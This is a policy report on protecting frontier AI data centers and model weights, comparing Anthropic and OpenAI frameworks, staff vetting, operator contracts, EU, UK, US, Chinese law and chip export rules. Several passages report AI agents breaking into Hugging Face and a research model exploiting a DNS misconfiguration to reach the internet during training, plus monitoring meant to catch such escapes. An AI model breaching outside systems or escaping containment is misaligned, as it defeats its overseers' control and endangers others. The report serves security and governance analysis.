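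At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer implements the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, makes sure it has enough resources, approves decisions on training and release, and decides what unclear passages mean. The officer and the chief executive must both approve risk assessments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

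Company policies also need rules for exceptions. Anthropic must report noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards, even temporary ones, generally in its next Risk Report, the public assessment it issues every three to six months. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic was still changing its own deadline after missing it.

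Anthropic relies partly on its own staff for internal checks. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives an update every quarter. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, so they could notice if the public version was misleading.

If the protection isn't ready, the company can delay training, hold back the release, restrict the model's uses, or go ahead anyway. The rule for this situation is the most expensive part of a policy to honour, and Anthropic rewrote its own rule in 2026.

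### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't put the required measures in place before its models reached the next capability level.

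Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, it lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses the chance to do safety research on the newest models.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, the promise to delay now covers two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

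- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises don't cover. But a firm promise would have been most useful in a close race, because that is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

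Anthropic's recommendation for developers also differs from its own plan on the security of model weights. For models that could stand in for a world-leading expert in designing new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that developers reach roughly RAND's SL4. For itself, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards it already has in place, to a wider range of uses.

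Anthropic's ASL-3 is not equivalent to SL3 on RAND's scale. SL3 should stop insiders as well as criminal groups, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must stop. It reasoned that the danger from biological weapons comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. That may be right about weapons, but it doesn't address a foreign state that wants the model for its own research and needs only one employee to help.

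For models that could automate research, Anthropic again recommends about SL4 security for the industry. Anthropic itself promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which it had started by April 2026. It also promises to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats. Research is a reasonable response to unsolved problems, but starting it doesn't guarantee that the protection will be ready by the time the model is.

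### OpenAI's two frameworks, and the other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, safeguards must also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The difference matters for a data center because an unreleased model can still be stolen or cause harm during training.

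In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it said explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This document is more specific about security than the first. The company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, screens employees and contractors, and runs models in isolated environments with restricted egress by default. The list, which is not exhaustive, doesn't mention confidential computing.

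The table compares the two companies. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II audit examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with chemical or biological weapons, risk of sabotage by AI, automated research | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement |
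| Attacker to be stopped | Its own ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders | The governance framework names no attacker level |
| Named standard | RAND's SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II |
| Outside review | A yearly check on procedure, and full review of Risk Reports in some cases | Security audits, plus four outside evaluators who study alignment and monitoring |
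| If protection isn't ready | Delay in the two situations described above | No release at High; safeguards required during development at Critical |

Neither company has made a firm public promise to withstand a named class of state attacker by a specific date. An engineer at either one could follow the policy exactly and still not know whether the data center is required to withstand an SL4 operation.

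Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published policies, and METR finds that the twelve documents all include capability thresholds and security for model weights. The companies include Nvidia, which makes chips, and Amazon and Microsoft, which run data centers that other developers rent. A framework for a company's own models may do little to protect a tenant's models in the same data center. Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. METR's covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which included a pledge to pause that Anthropic has since narrowed.

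### What OpenAI's policy did in 2026

The clearest test so far of what happens when protection isn't ready came in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, and better protection and encryption for the weights.

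On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some of Astra's training and testing met the new standard, but that a significant number of jobs were still held up by the pause. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research. It had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

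The new rules required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. OpenAI also redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not by itself open a route to the internet. A new monitoring system pages the security, safety and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. The company accepted this substantial overhead without a regulator's order.

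OpenAI's preparation was weaker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had not specified its response to Critical capabilities. When the trigger was met, the company was still implementing many of the controls that the trigger required, which is why so much work had to stop. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had also focused on the jobs it considered riskiest and left out some training and inference that used tools. The company expanded monitoring only after July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

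Despite the tighter rules, on 20 September a research model in training used a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses, to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable.

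By November this had become an internal rule for some research. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

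Most of these changes aim to keep a model from escaping, and some would also make it harder to steal. They don't address the risk that an employee is bribed or that a server arrives with altered firmware. Almost all the information about these changes comes from OpenAI.

### Rules for the people with access

A policy has to apply to individual employees, because someone with legitimate access can bypass many technical controls. In *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

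Thiergart and her co-authors propose five sensitivity levels for staff in the SL5 draft. The level depends on a person's access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure, and three things increase with it:

- **Vetting** starts with baseline checks. At the two highest levels it includes interviews with the employee and with references, whose accounts the company verifies.
- **Monitoring** starts with periodic criminal record checks and account audits. At the top, the company closely watches what the person does on restricted systems.
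- **Obligations** start with an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top they include special rules for custodians of the weights and restrictions after the person leaves.

Only people at the fifth level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. People at the fourth level need a fifth-level escort throughout their visit, as do suppliers' technicians who come to repair machines. Interlocking doors at each entrance prevent anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

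The two-person rule also covers computer operations on the weights, and at least one of the two people who approve an operation must be at the fifth level. Thiergart and colleagues want the system to enforce this, for instance by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can use it alone. In its general guidance on such controls, NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and warns companies to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second approval could endanger the public. A policy therefore needs an emergency procedure, which must also be protected because an attacker could stage an emergency.

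Anthropic published a plan with some similar features in October 2024, though it called the descriptions non-binding. Employees would have different clearance levels. Anyone who needed the weights would get temporary access after giving a reason, using a hardware security device and getting a colleague's approval. The company also planned to plant fake model weights that would set off an alarm if anyone accessed them. For the stage when AI can automate research, it recommends controls that even a developer's chief executive could not easily get around.

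These rules take time and may drive away staff. Thiergart said in her talk that the strict division of information common in US government programmes would reduce productivity too much for AI companies. She also considered government clearances too slow, and noted that many technical employees are not US citizens. The five levels are meant to come as close to government vetting as a private company can. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether that is close enough for SL5, since companies lack some of the information and legal powers that states have.

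The draft also makes a company security officer responsible for accrediting the protected facility. Someone with authority has to accredit it before work can begin, but the officer may be under pressure to approve a building the company urgently needs.

### Contracts between developer and operator

A developer's policy binds only its own employees, so a developer that rents computing power has to put its requirements for the operator's staff into the contract. Cloud companies usually start from what they call shared responsibility, in which the operator protects the building, the hardware and the software that separates customers, while the customer protects what it installs and decides who may log in.

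That division leaves gaps in an AI model's security. Suppose the chip maker issues a firmware update for a serious flaw. The developer wants it installed immediately, but the operator wants to keep its machines running. If the contract sets no deadline, both companies can follow their own policies while the flaw remains unpatched. The contract also needs to specify who may use the management network, who can see its logs, who holds the encryption keys, how soon the operator must report a break-in, and whether the developer may inspect the site.

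Attestation reduces how much the developer has to take on trust, but it doesn't remove the danger of physical attacks, so the developer still depends on the operator's guards and on what the contract requires of them.

The SL5 draft extends the obligations down the supply chain. A company ranks its suppliers by how critical their parts are, assesses them continuously against a security baseline, and buys from an approved list. Its suppliers must place the same requirements on their own subcontractors. This matters in a data center because the person who maintains the cooling or delivers a rack may work for a firm the developer has never dealt with.

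Developers' public policies show little of how they do this now. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI uses access controls and inspections to protect the sites that host its models, but its framework doesn't specify who carries out the inspections or what happens when a site fails one. The contracts are usually confidential, so even when a developer's policy requires tight control of access to its weights, outsiders usually can't tell whether that requirement binds the technicians in a rented building.

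### What outsiders can know

Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, since a full description of their defences would help an attacker. They disclose which kinds of control they use, but seldom enough detail to judge how well those controls work. ISO certification and SOC 2 audits provide some independent evidence, but neither shows where a company falls on RAND's scale.

Anthropic discloses where it has redacted its Risk Reports and tries to give a short reason. It must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions for themselves. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. About once a year, a separate reviewer checks whether the company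 followed its main procedures. Anthropic specifies that this review does not cover substantive outcomes, so the company could pass it with weak security.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire and offered them access to internal resources such as unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the access fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

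Apollo's terms show how such an arrangement can limit what the public learns. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. These are fairly strong terms for a company to accept voluntarily, but they apply to work on whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None of the four evaluators is assigned to find out whether a foreign intelligence agency could steal the weights.

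The best available estimate of the security levels AI developers have reached is informal and old. On 30 May 2025, Thiergart said in *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, while a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and some were much lower. She based this on her own contact with the companies and noted that none of it was public. Her position at the SL5 Task Force gave her an unusually good view, but she did not describe a repeatable method or name the companies at each level. The estimate also predates the changes of 2026, so companies may well have improved since.

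Agreement is firmer about Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of the scale. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, states that current best practice at leading AI organisations does not reach SL5. That judgement comes from people whose project exists because security is too weak, but it fits the technical record, since developers can't yet buy accelerators that meet the SL5 draft.

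### The case for voluntary policy, and its weakness

Companies can act quickly. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night and announced a pause the next day, long before a government could have drafted an order. Companies also employ the engineers who know which jobs can run code or reach the internet, so OpenAI could review its jobs one at a time instead of shutting everything down until the rebuilding was finished.

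A policy can also push a company to prepare even if nobody can enforce it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay that shares its title with Anthropic's announcement, argues that a company that has publicly tied a capability to a safeguard will work hard to have the safeguard ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. The essay's author worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies. Anthropic considers this pressure to prepare one of the successes of its earlier policy, though the evidence is mostly its own account.

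A RAND report on compliance models includes self-regulation as one of four options, with the government contributing to security standards, sharing intelligence and lending technical expertise. This would give companies some of what they lack, particularly knowledge of how foreign agencies operate.

The main weakness is that a company can rewrite its own promises. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some strengthened outside oversight, but the first narrowed the pledge to pause. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Competition is therefore a written condition in both companies' policies. A data center takes years to build, so a security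 team can't be confident that the rule behind an expensive requirement will still apply when the building opens.

Anthropic's board must approve such changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a record of them. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI wrote that framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so it no longer has full control over the framework's contents.

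## What governments require, and what they offer in return for security

A government can require companies by law to protect AI data centers better, and penalise those that don't. It can also attach security conditions to something companies want, such as public land, a government contract or permission to buy advanced chips. Unlike a legal duty, a condition binds only the companies that want the benefit, and it loses its force if the government grants the benefit anyway. Since 2025 the US federal government has relied mainly on benefits, and it has dropped some of the security conditions once attached to them.

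### Critical infrastructure in the United States

No federal law sets a security standard for private AI data centers. The nearest equivalent is critical infrastructure status, which brings an industry closer federal attention. ARI (2026), a report by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the 2001 legal definition of critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognises 16 sectors, including energy, communications and information technology, and each has a lead agency.

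NSM-22, a presidential memorandum from 2024, covers 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and none of them is a data center sector. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) therefore seems right that the industry has no designation under the memorandum. It argues that, as a result, no federal agency has to analyse new risks to the industry, coordinate with companies or lead the response to an attack. Lee wrote that NSM-22 had designated data centers as a critical part of US infrastructure. She may have had in mind the many data centers that fall partly within information technology, or serve hospitals and banks that belong to other sectors. That still leaves several agencies with a partial interest and none in charge. The memorandum's future is also uncertain, since President Trump ordered a review of it in March 2025.

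Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee made a similar complaint at a House hearing, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The article reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the US data center market, so trouble at one company could spread to many sectors at once.

ARI wants the government to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, covering models, weights, data centers and chips. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already manages eight sectors, would lead it. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), companies would get, often for free, help during an incident, security software, access to a federal monitoring system, and real-time threat intelligence.

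Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that he expects at least the most capable models to get this protection one day, perhaps through an existing sector. He said the space and cloud industries have asked for the same status, and he predicted that agencies would fight over who leads on AI.

The status would mainly give operators somewhere to turn for help. It would not by itself set an egress limit or require a second person to approve access to the weights. Its clearest legal consequence would be a duty to report incidents. Regulators were expected to finish the rule setting out that duty in autumn 2026, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*.

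The White House has preferred to instruct its own agencies. A June 2026 presidential memo directs national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In September, six companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord with the president (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*). Udinmwen warned in June that a law on the security and sustainability of federal data centers would soon lapse, with no sign of a replacement (2026, *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires*).

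### Who bears the legal duty

The European Union, the United Kingdom and China all place security duties on data center operators, or have drafted laws to do so. California, New York and the EU's AI Act regulate AI developers. The difference matters most when a developer rents its machines, because a duty on the developer may not directly affect the data center operator.

| Measure | Who must act | Protection required | Who checks | How far it reaches |
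|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Companies that sell data center or cloud services | Measures proportionate to the risk, including physical risks | National authorities | Operator and building |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators of larger data centers | Measures proportionate to the risk | The technology ministry and Ofcom, the communications regulator | Operator and building |
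| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office | Developer, and the building through the developer |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Published practices for securing unreleased weights | The state attorney general | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | An office in the state's financial regulator | Developer |
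| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators, with stricter duties for critical ones | Controls graded by the system's importance | Police and sector regulators | Operator and its systems |

Britain added data centers to its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gave operators closer government support during emergencies but imposed no new security duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would add them. It covers data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that AI clusters can draw hundreds of megawatts, so a large AI facility would exceed either threshold. The paper argues for treating AI data centers as critical infrastructure because many industries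 depend on a few providers, so a breach at one site could spread across borders.

The NIS2 directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by October 2024, covers access control, encryption, suppliers and disaster recovery. National authorities can inspect the most important operators and fine them up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the directive's preamble, however, data center services do not include facilities that a company owns and runs only for its own use. A developer that trains models in its own building and sells no computing power to others might therefore fall outside these duties.

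Article 55 of the AI Act partly closes that gap. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A company that trains its model in Texas has the same duty if it puts the model on the European market. If the company rents its machines, it must get the operator's cooperation by contract.

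A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet the duty. Companies that sign it must define a security goal that names the attackers their defences should stop. These must include outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect. Companies should also keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, use encryption, and limit physical access, though they may use alternatives that achieve the same ends. The code does not specify how capable an insider they must plan for, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which leaves out sophisticated insiders, would be enough.

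Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign must still show in another way that it complies with Article 55. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, and it issued information requests that month. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million.

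California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is small for a company of this size. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that openly describes modest security and delivers it has complied.

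New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposes no security duty as of December 2026. As amended, it resembles California's law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state routinely inspects data centers. Both laws let developers write their own security commitments but make it harder to abandon them quietly, which is useful given how often companies have rewritten their policies.

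China gives the state a more direct role. Lee notes that its 2016 Cybersecurity Law required data centers to have defences against domestic and foreign threats. The law uses a scheme that sorts systems into five grades. Operators must register systems at the third grade and above with the police and have an approved firm test them regularly. Rules from 2021 add duties for critical information infrastructure, including background checks on key security staff and a security review of purchases that might affect national security. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the fines.

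Background checks and state review of purchases are close to measures that the SL5 draft calls for and that private companies find hard to carry out alone. The Chinese state also gains extensive access to the companies it protects. China's published rules don't show whether its AI data centers are more secure in practice, and the authorities don't publish a list of the facilities they treat as critical.

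### Federal land without security proposals

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It offered developers sites on federal land for AI data centers and their power plants. Lee reports that operators who wanted to build there had to submit security proposals. This was a straightforward conditional benefit, and the conditions could have covered the building itself because the government would have been the landlord.

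President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. His replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, also offers federal land, along with faster permits and possible financial support. A project can qualify by costing at least $500 million, needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, or protecting national security, but it doesn't have to meet a security standard. The Department of Energy had already picked 16 possible sites for rapid construction, and Lee worried that the choice might not take security into account.

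When she wrote, no one had yet built an AI data center on this land. TechRadar's *New US bill seeks to block data centers from federal forests* reported that several projects were under way or under discussion by November 2026. Brookfield was pursuing a large campus at a nuclear enrichment site in Kentucky, and Carlyle and CyrusOne were developing projects on Army-controlled properties in Texas and Utah. The Army has good reason to care who works on its property, and an agency can still write security terms into each lease, but builders can't plan for terms that depend on each negotiation.

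The bill reported by TechRadar would bar new data centers on Forest Service and Interior Department land unless Congress authorised them. Its supporters are concerned about water, wildlife, noise and local consent. Using land as an incentive for security therefore has a weakness, because Congress could withdraw the benefit for unrelated reasons.

### The AI Action Plan and federal contracts

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for high-security data centers, but Lee found that it mentions such standards only for facilities that the military and intelligence agencies use. That scope makes sense for protecting government secrets, but it leaves out the commercial data centers where developers train their most capable models, which a foreign intelligence agency may want just as much. Lee also criticises the plan for encouraging companies to build data centers abroad without asking for security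 in return.

The government already has leverage as a customer. A cloud company that wants federal business generally has to pass FedRAMP, a programme that assesses and then monitors its security. An independent assessor usually does the checking. Unlike California's law, FedRAMP covers the operator and the building, with requirements for staff and physical access as well as software. Defence contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information need certification under a separate Pentagon scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification.

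FedRAMP covers only the service that the government buys. A cloud company can run an approved region for federal agencies while training a new model in another building under weaker rules. Neither programme was designed to protect terabytes of model weights on tens of thousands of linked accelerators. To protect the most valuable models through procurement, the government would have to set conditions on how a supplier trains and stores them, including on machines that never handle government data.

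### G42, from agreement to inspection

Control over chip exports is the US government's strongest leverage over data centers abroad, because developers everywhere want American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, can refuse a shipment or attach conditions to it. The case of G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), shows how this licensing works and how much of it is secret.

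The two governments first negotiated an agreement on AI. The talks took months and focused partly on risks from China, according to The Edge Singapore, and the agreement included terms to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. The chips themselves then needed a licence from BIS. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS would discuss these requirements with the companies and monitor compliance.

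No further terms are public. People familiar with the agreements declined to describe the security conditions to reporters, so outsiders don't know whether G42 had to isolate its management network, vet its technicians or admit American inspectors. Keeping the details of a defence secret is reasonable, but when the standard is also secret, other operators can't learn from it and nobody outside the two governments can judge whether "rigorous" means SL2 or SL4.

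Eight months later, a new US rule loosened export controls on chips, military equipment and satellites for the UAE, as Freifeld (2026) reported on 10 July in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment to the UAE*. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that advanced chips still need a licence to enter the country unless they go to UAE government agencies, to eight named American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, or to firms that BIS has approved. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, received approval for 270 days.

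That period ends on 6 April 2027, by which time the two must become "U.S. companies" or apply to keep their status. The requirement is 17 words in a rule of roughly 5,000, and export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen anything like it (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). Nobody knows whether incorporating in an American state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority of its shares, but neither step would change who has physical access to a data center in Abu Dhabi.

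The chips licensed in 2025 presumably remain subject to their licence conditions, but G42 can now buy more without a licence. When BIS decides whether to renew an approval, it may consider the company's compliance record, along with wider national security and foreign policy interests. Security could therefore become more important again in April, if BIS chooses to give weight to that record.

Politics seems to have mattered more than security engineering in July. The UAE had fought alongside the United States against Iran, and American officials saw this as proof that it was a reliable ally, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. According to the same article, the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, had become a major business partner of the Trump family. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. BIS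 did cite the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology, but keeping chips out of China doesn't ensure that the data centers housing them are secure against foreign agencies.

The United States had earlier tried to publish the security standards it expected. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a 2024 programme under which a foreign data center could meet physical and cyber security standards once and then receive shipments under a general authorisation. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have imposed baseline security obligations on such data centers a year later, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It also put export controls on some model weights.

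The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it, including the export control list's entry for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### Rules about who rents the chips

The November rule deals mainly with a gap in the existing controls. A Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around shipment restrictions.

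A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Connected data centers count together. A data center that already exceeds the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

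Suppliers must keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the operator can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. A Federal Register document from January 2026 sets a similar condition for chips sold to China itself, requiring the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users.

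Unlike most American security measures, the new rule binds foreign operators. It requires them to know their customers, but an operator could screen every tenant perfectly and still leave the control processors on its servers open to attack. The rule protects America's lead in computing power much more than it protects the models on those servers.

The rule's legal basis may also be weak. BIS previously advised that providing computing power as a service did not count as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to expand its powers in this area, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Operators abroad may hesitate to rebuild their procedures around a rule that a court could strike down.

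Enforcement depends heavily on BIS having the time and political support to investigate. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, for suspected chip smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until November 2026, after weeks of press coverage, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

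Congress may tighten the rules further. By the end of November 2026, the leaders of both parties in the House had backed putting chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. One proposal that Lau and colleagues describe would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. This proposal also concerns who may use the hardware and has little bearing on how well an operator protects it.

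### Drones over the Gulf

The war with Iran exposed facilities abroad to a danger that export licences barely address. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reported that strikes in March 2026 hit two AWS facilities in the UAE and damaged two of AWS's zones there. A zone is a group of data centers that AWS keeps separate from other nearby zones, so that a failure in one shouldn't stop the others. In September AWS said it could not restore data and resources that existed in only one of its UAE zones.

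The damage therefore lasted longer than the temporary outages of March suggested. Montgomery (2026) told a House committee in April that Iran was launching drones and missiles at data centers in the region. Johnson also mentions Ukrainian drone strikes that disrupted the Russian online retailer Wildberries, though the target may not have been a data center.

An operator can reinforce a roof, add generators and move its fuel tanks, but it can't legally or practically run its own air defence, and it can't retaliate against a state or negotiate a ceasefire with one. The UAE intercepted hundreds of missiles during the war, but the AWS sites were still hit. A developer's choice of location determines which air force and alliance defend the site and which countries are nearby, and no company policy can make up for a poor choice.

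Customers that had copied their data to an undamaged site could carry on. This approach suits most business data, but for model weights it conflicts with the advice to keep as few copies in as few places as possible, because each backup is another copy that could be stolen. A developer that needs protection from both missiles and theft might keep an encrypted backup at a second site with equally strict controls and store the key elsewhere. This costs more than ordinary cloud storage but much less than losing the model.

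The strikes also complicate decisions to build American-designed facilities in the Gulf. Stargate UAE, a data center project involving OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, depends on the UAE's defences and its relations with Iran. The US government eased the export rules four months after the strikes, partly to reward the UAE's help in the same war. Easing them encourages companies to put more valuable equipment in a region where a hostile state has shown it can hit data centers.

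This makes the domestic gap that the American Security Project identified look more serious. If a drone hit a private data center in Virginia, police, the military and several civilian agencies would all have some role, and the operator would need to know beforehand which would lead.

### The price of conditions

Lee wants binding national rules with significant fines, and benefits such as tax breaks or federal land for companies that meet strong security requirements. She acknowledges that operators already have reasons to avoid leaks and outages, but argues that defending against the most capable attackers takes more money than those reasons will justify. IAPS explains that a firm is likely to spend too little on prevention because a breach can also harm national security and other companies, and the firm doesn't pay for all of that harm.

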